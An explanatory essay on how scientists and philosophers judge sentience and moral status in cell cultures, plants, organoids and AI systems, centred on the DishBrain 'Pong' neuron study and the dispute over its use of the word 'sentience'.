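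A single-celled paramecium backs away from acid and may fire tiny threads in defence, which looks a little like pain. *Animal sentience* suggests that even people who believe fish are sentient will doubt that this cell is, because it has no nervous system. But some scientists say that fish can't feel pain because they have no neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain. Anyone who accepts the first objection and rejects the second needs what Birch calls a theory of defeaters, to explain which missing features cancel the evidence from behaviour. Rouleau and Levin, who call for equal standards, need such a theory too, or they will have to count the paramecium's retreat from acid as evidence of pain.

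The complexity index has the same problem outside the skull. In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, researchers applied measures of this family to networks of neurons grown in a dish. The scores are useful for comparing one culture with another. But the cut-off of 0.31 came from people who could say whether they had been conscious. Without such reports from cultures, a score of 0.4 in a dish has no established meaning.

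Researchers disagree about whether to assume by default that computers aren't conscious. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, discusses a recent *Nature* article in which Seth, Block and Tononi conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be conscious however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume it isn't. He objects that they define intelligence as "doing, or performing functions", so anything cognitive science can measure in a machine counts as intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness. Rouleau and Levin, by contrast, expect that sentient systems may be abundant and go unnoticed. An experiment on a chip or a gene network can't settle this disagreement until both sides agree on something that would count as a sign of experience.

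## What does each approach permit and forbid in practice?

Biologists have to describe their results, and decide how to treat the things they study, long before anyone settles which systems have feelings. The table shows what each approach usually allows them to claim. Philosophy-first researchers disagree, so their rows give a typical view.

| Claim | Approach | Permits | Forbids | Leaves open |
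|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This tissue remembers" | Engineering-first | Saying so if an earlier treatment changes how the tissue responds later | Saying so because its growth looks purposeful | Whether memory is the most useful description |
| | Philosophy-first | "Memory" as a technical term for a stored trace | Concluding that the tissue recalls its past | How the trace works |
| "This thermostat wants 20 °C" | Engineering-first | Treating 20 °C as its goal in the control sense | Adding hopes that predict nothing more | Whether goal language is worth using for so simple a device |
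| | Philosophy-first | "Wants" as a figure of speech | A literal desire | What a machine would need in order to have one |
| "This cell culture is sentient" | Engineering-first | Testing what it can learn | Ruling sentience out because it isn't an animal | Whether it feels anything |
| | Philosophy-first | "Sentient" in a stated technical sense | Inferring feeling from learning alone | Whether it feels anything |
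| "This system can be wronged" | Engineering-first | Asking what people owe to new kinds of agent | Excluding a system because someone built it | Which abilities matter morally |
| | Philosophy-first | Arguing from its feelings or interests | Arguing from how well people can control it | Which systems have feelings or interests |

The claims about sentience and wronging matter most in practice, because someone who gets them wrong may hurt something.

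### Neurons that play *Pong*

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reported that brain cells in a dish had learned to play a simple version of *Pong*, the arcade game in which a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. To make the system, which they called DishBrain, the researchers took cells from the brains of mouse embryos, or grew human neurons from stem cells, and spread them in a flat layer on a chip covered with electrodes. A mouse culture started with about 800,000 cells.

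The game ran as a loop:

1. Eight electrodes stimulated one area of the culture. The choice of electrode and the rate of the pulses, from 4 to 40 a second, carried information about the ball's position.
2. A computer measured activity in other areas and used it to move the paddle up or down.
3. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes gave the same brief burst of pulses.
4. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

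The cells received no food or drug as a reward. Kagan and colleagues were testing the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. The principle implies that living systems act to make their inputs more predictable. If so, a culture should learn to hit the ball because hitting it prevents the noise.

The researchers compared the average rally in the first 5 minutes of a session with the average in the remaining 15.

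| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes |
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes |
| Neurons that received no information about the ball | 42 | No |
| A chip with nutrient fluid and no cells | 80 | No |
| Random noise in a computer | 38 | No |

The random noise moved the paddle more than the neurons did but performed no better than the other controls, so extra movement doesn't explain the neurons' improvement.

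For human neurons, the average improvement was about 0.9 times the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the improvements across sessions. The published p-value, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, may understate how easily chance could produce this result, because it treats the 138 sessions as independent. They came from only 11 cultures, and sessions with the same culture may resemble one another. The human neurons also started worse than the chip without cells, so part of their improvement only made up for a bad start. Still, both kinds of neurons had longer rallies than every control group in the last 15 minutes. They didn't reliably keep the skill between sessions, and seemed to relearn it each time.

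Another 486 sessions tested the feedback. Cultures that received noise after a miss improved significantly, but those that received silence or whose ball simply bounced back did not. Information about the ball was therefore not enough for learning.

Kagan and colleagues mention a more mechanical explanation of the result. The predictable burst may stabilise the connections between cells, while the noise disrupts them. A network that rearranges itself after misses and stays the same after hits will tend to end up in an arrangement that hits the ball. The homeostat, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s, worked on a similar principle, changing its own settings at random whenever one of its readings went out of bounds.

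The culture is probably a poor candidate for having a goal under Bourrat and Barron's test of self-maintenance. They exclude organoids, small structures grown from stem cells that resemble parts of organs, because organoids would die in most places in a laboratory. A layer of neurons on a chip would too. Kagan and colleagues describe the behaviour as "externally defined", since the experimenters chose what counted as success.

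### The word in the title

Kagan and colleagues proposed that the cultures met a formal definition of sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A phone that learns its owner's preferred screen brightness would arguably meet this definition too. But many people who saw the title probably took "sentience" to mean feeling.

Thirty scientists objected in the same journal. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) challenged the key claim that a single layer of neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior" and called the widespread negative reaction among scientists legitimate.

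Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a weaker sense than usual. They explained that in work on the free energy principle, "surprise" is a measure of how improbable an input is, and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They had added a clear definition of sentience after comments on an earlier draft. Noting that researchers have counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence, they proposed that papers include glossaries until the field agrees on standard terms.

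A glossary would help people who read the paper but not people who see only the headline, whereas the word "responsive" would have misled nobody. Their defence also weakens the separation between the technical and ordinary senses, because they say their approach supports projects that test theories of consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth avoids the word "sentience" partly because some people use it for mere responsiveness, and he cites the DishBrain papers as examples.

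Both sides could accept every measurement. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), called the work "super cool" and the results unsurprising, since networks in the brain learn this way. But she described the cells' behavior as "simple" circuit responses. A title such as "Neurons in a dish adjust to feedback from a simulated game" would have reported the same discovery. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), which compares the cultures with machine-learning programs, uses the phrase "simple biological intelligence". That phrase is still open to argument, but it doesn't suggest that the cells feel anything.

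### Are plants conscious?

"Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness" (2019), by the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz and colleagues, relies on a survey of animal brains by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who concluded that only vertebrates, arthropods (such as insects and crabs) and cephalopods (such as octopuses) have brains complex enough for consciousness. "Debunking a myth" (2020), by Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues, answers twelve claims by supporters of plant consciousness.

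Mallatt and colleagues disagree with supporters of plant consciousness partly over definitions. Some supporters had described consciousness as being aware of the environment and integrating information for purposeful behaviour. Mallatt and colleagues accept this description only if "aware" means that the plant feels something and "purposeful" means more than adaptive, because otherwise any seedling that bends towards light would count as conscious.

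*Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* (2021) replied that although plants have no obvious brain, nobody can dismiss the possibility that they have something that does the same job. This is a fair objection to arguments based only on anatomy, since a dialysis machine does much of a kidney's work without looking like one. But it isn't evidence that plants actually have something that does a brain's job.

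Research on peas shows why a rule about categories can't replace an experiment. In 2016 the ecologist Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings could learn as Pavlov's dogs did. The seedlings grew in Y-shaped tubes, where a breeze from a fan signalled which arm the light would come from. Later, without any light, most grew into the arm that the breeze indicated. In 2020 the biologist Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants, and with scorers who didn't know how each plant had been trained, and found no evidence of learning. Gagliano's group disputed whether the conditions were similar enough to those of the original experiment.

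Someone certain that plants can't learn would have run neither experiment. Mallatt and colleagues say the result is irrelevant to consciousness anyway, because this kind of learning doesn't require consciousness. That is reasonable, since even a simulated gene network with a latch can pass a Pavlovian test. But a successful replication would still have been an important discovery about plants.

Mallatt and colleagues use evidence rather than definition to judge whether plants are conscious. They look for advanced learning from rewards and punishments as a sign of emotion, and for an internal map of the surroundings as a sign of conscious images. They conclude that plants show neither, but researchers could still find evidence of one or both. They acknowledge that the link between these abilities and feeling is an assumption.

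Supporters of plant consciousness sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. *The CBC theory and its entailments* (2023) defends the theory that all cells are conscious and infers that plants are "conscious, sentient beings". It also cites evidence that plants learn, communicate and are sensitive to anaesthetics. This evidence shows that plants respond to their surroundings in complex ways, but it supports a claim about experience only if such responses require experience. *Cell consciousness* (2024) objects that the CBC theory lacks empirical evidence.

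Mallatt and colleagues add that brain injuries reduce a person's consciousness, whereas losing other cells doesn't. This is good evidence about what the person's consciousness depends on, but it can't show that the lost cells had no experiences of their own, because the person couldn't report them. The same problem makes the theory very hard to test.

The dispute has become personal. *Plant intelligence dux* (2024) accuses a "small group of highly conservative scientists" of exaggeration and error, while Mallatt and colleagues warn that claims about plant consciousness could misdirect research money and government policy. Bourrat and Barron similarly think seeing goals everywhere is at least as counterproductive as an irrational fear of language about goals.

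However, it is easier to correct researchers who claim a system has a mind because they have redefined a word than to make up for an experiment nobody ran, since readers can reject the definition and still use the data. This is a good reason to be generous about which experiments are worth running and strict about how researchers announce the results.

### Control and moral status

To wrong something is to fail to give it the treatment it is owed. Someone who dents a parked car damages the car but wrongs its owner. Most philosophers think a being that can suffer can be wronged, and some think having interests or goals of its own could be enough, but these properties are different from being easy to predict and control.

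Drivers can control a car's speed exactly with cruise control, and nobody thinks the car minds. A baby with colic may cry for hours whatever its parents try. The baby is much harder to control than the car, but how people treat the baby clearly matters more.

The history of surgery on newborns shows how badly control can mislead. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain as adults do. A muscle relaxant kept the baby still, which gave the surgeon the necessary control but would have done nothing for any pain. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a small trial in which some premature babies also received a strong painkiller. These babies had smaller hormonal stress responses and fewer complications than the others. The results gave doctors a good reason to change their practice,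 even though the hard problem of consciousness remained unsolved.

Experiments on control can still provide evidence about a being's interests. If a crab gives up a good shelter to avoid an electric shock, the experimenter learns that the crab gives some priority to avoiding the shock. To conclude that the shock hurts, the experimenter needs a further reason to think that such trade-offs involve feeling.

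Levin and Resnik write that finding degrees of mind in unfamiliar bodies raises sharper questions about "what we owe the agents that we create". They want ethicists to stop using human cognition as the standard and to replace "ancient binary categories", such as human and machine, because these will not fit the hybrids that engineers may build. They also warn that a cell culture without eyes or limbs may still have a body in the relevant sense, since it may be regulating chemical or electrical states that people can't easily observe.

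These are good reasons to look for neglected interests, but they don't establish which agents people have obligations to. Levin and Resnik's definition doesn't require an agent to be conscious or even alive, and they count viruses, corporations and thermostats as agents. Turning down a thermostat doesn't wrong it, so their framework needs an additional account of what matters morally. The capacity to suffer is the obvious place to start.

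### Acting before the theory is settled

Birch argues in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that people can protect a being without first agreeing on a theory of consciousness. He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. The precautions should be proportionate to the risks, and he wants panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to judge whether they are.

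Britain has already made law in roughly this way. In 2021 Birch led a review of more than 300 studies of octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The reviewers used eight criteria, including whether an animal protects its wounds and whether it weighs the risk of injury against a reward. They did not have to decide between integrated information theory and its rivals. Parliament then included these animals in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

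The same approach can apply to brain tissue in a laboratory. The Wall Street Journal's *When the Brain Cells in the Petri Dish Stare Back* describes brain organoids that spontaneously developed the precursors of eyes. The essay presents these as disturbing, but a structure that might one day detect light is not yet evidence of feeling. Birch suggests treating an organoid as a sentience candidate if it develops a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. DishBrain, a flat layer of cortical cells, has no such structure.

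Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue in *Playing Brains* that, on its creators' own scientific assumptions, DishBrain's design may risk causing artificial suffering. The training depends on a stimulus, the noise after a miss, that the culture adjusts to avoid. If "avoid" and "surprise" are only technical terms, this does not imply suffering. But some supporters of the free energy principle hope that it will also help to explain feelings, and if it does, the noise might be unpleasant. Researchers who rely on the principle to call the cells sentient should also take it seriously when considering the cells' welfare.

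Cortical Labs' *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?* announces a joint effort between DishBrain's creators, bioethicists and medical researchers to develop an ethical framework for the technology. One possible precaution would be to replace the noise with silence, but the researchers would then lose their main result, and they would have to decide whether the risk of suffering justified the loss.

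Precaution still depends on philosophical priors, because someone must decide which possibilities are realistic. If the theory that all cells are conscious counted as realistic, people might need to justify washing their hands. But people with different priors can often agree on a precaution more easily than on a theory. For example, two doctors who disagree about what makes a baby conscious can both choose to give the baby a painkiller.

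### Predicting artificial systems

Chalmers wants researchers to identify the goals, probabilities and models of the world in AI systems, which are useful for predicting what the systems will do. If a chess program has the goal of winning its opponent's queen, and its model of the board shows that the queen is undefended, it will probably take the queen. An engineer could in principle predict the move from the program's algorithm, and Chalmers accepts that such predictions will often be better. But the description in terms of goals is easier for people to follow and gives a reason for the move.

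It doesn't show whether the program minds losing. Chalmers says that to infer a system's experiences from its computations, researchers may also need a scientific theory of how computations give rise to experiences. He adds that if a future system is conscious and fully rational, it might have moral status similar to a human's, and recording its thoughts could violate its privacy.

Examining the system's internal structure still requires such a theory. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) compares two ways of deciding whether an artificial system can act. One is to observe its behaviour, as a field biologist would. The other is to look for the right internal organisation, as a physiologist would. But researchers disagree about what that organisation is. Some require the ability to act for reasons, others central control of the whole system, and others something like a living body.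 A language model might meet one of these conditions and fail another, and even a system that met them all might feel nothing.

### How to read a paper about minds

When a paper uses a mental word, a reader can first find its operational definition, meaning what the researchers measured when they used the word. The reader can then reread the title with that definition in place of the word. *Plant emotion revisited* (2026), for example, uses "emotion" for processes that need not involve awareness. A reader who makes the substitution will not conclude from the title that a plant can be sad.

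The next step is to look for a rival description that predicts the same result and check whether the researchers tested it. Supporters of cell consciousness have pointed out that single cells can find their way through mazes, as if they were thinking ahead. Mallatt and colleagues cite an experiment in which Luke Tweedy and colleagues found a simpler explanation. The cells break down the chemical that attracts them, so its concentration falls quickly in a dead end but stays higher along a path that leads to the source. The cells can then follow the difference around corners. A researcher who still wanted to credit them with foresight would need to show that they can solve a maze where this method fails.

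Finally, a reader can look for the sentence where a claim about what a system does becomes a claim about what it feels. *G. T. Fechner (1848)* (2026), a paper on a nineteenth-century defender of plant minds, suggests that plants may not need complex thought to "feel", because their heightened sensitivity may be enough. It puts the word "sentience" in brackets after "sensitivity", as if the two meant the same thing. Botanists can measure how sensitive plants are to light, touch and gravity, but the claim that this sensitivity comes with any feeling needs a separate argument. A reader who finds no such argument can reject the claim about feeling and still accept the measurements.
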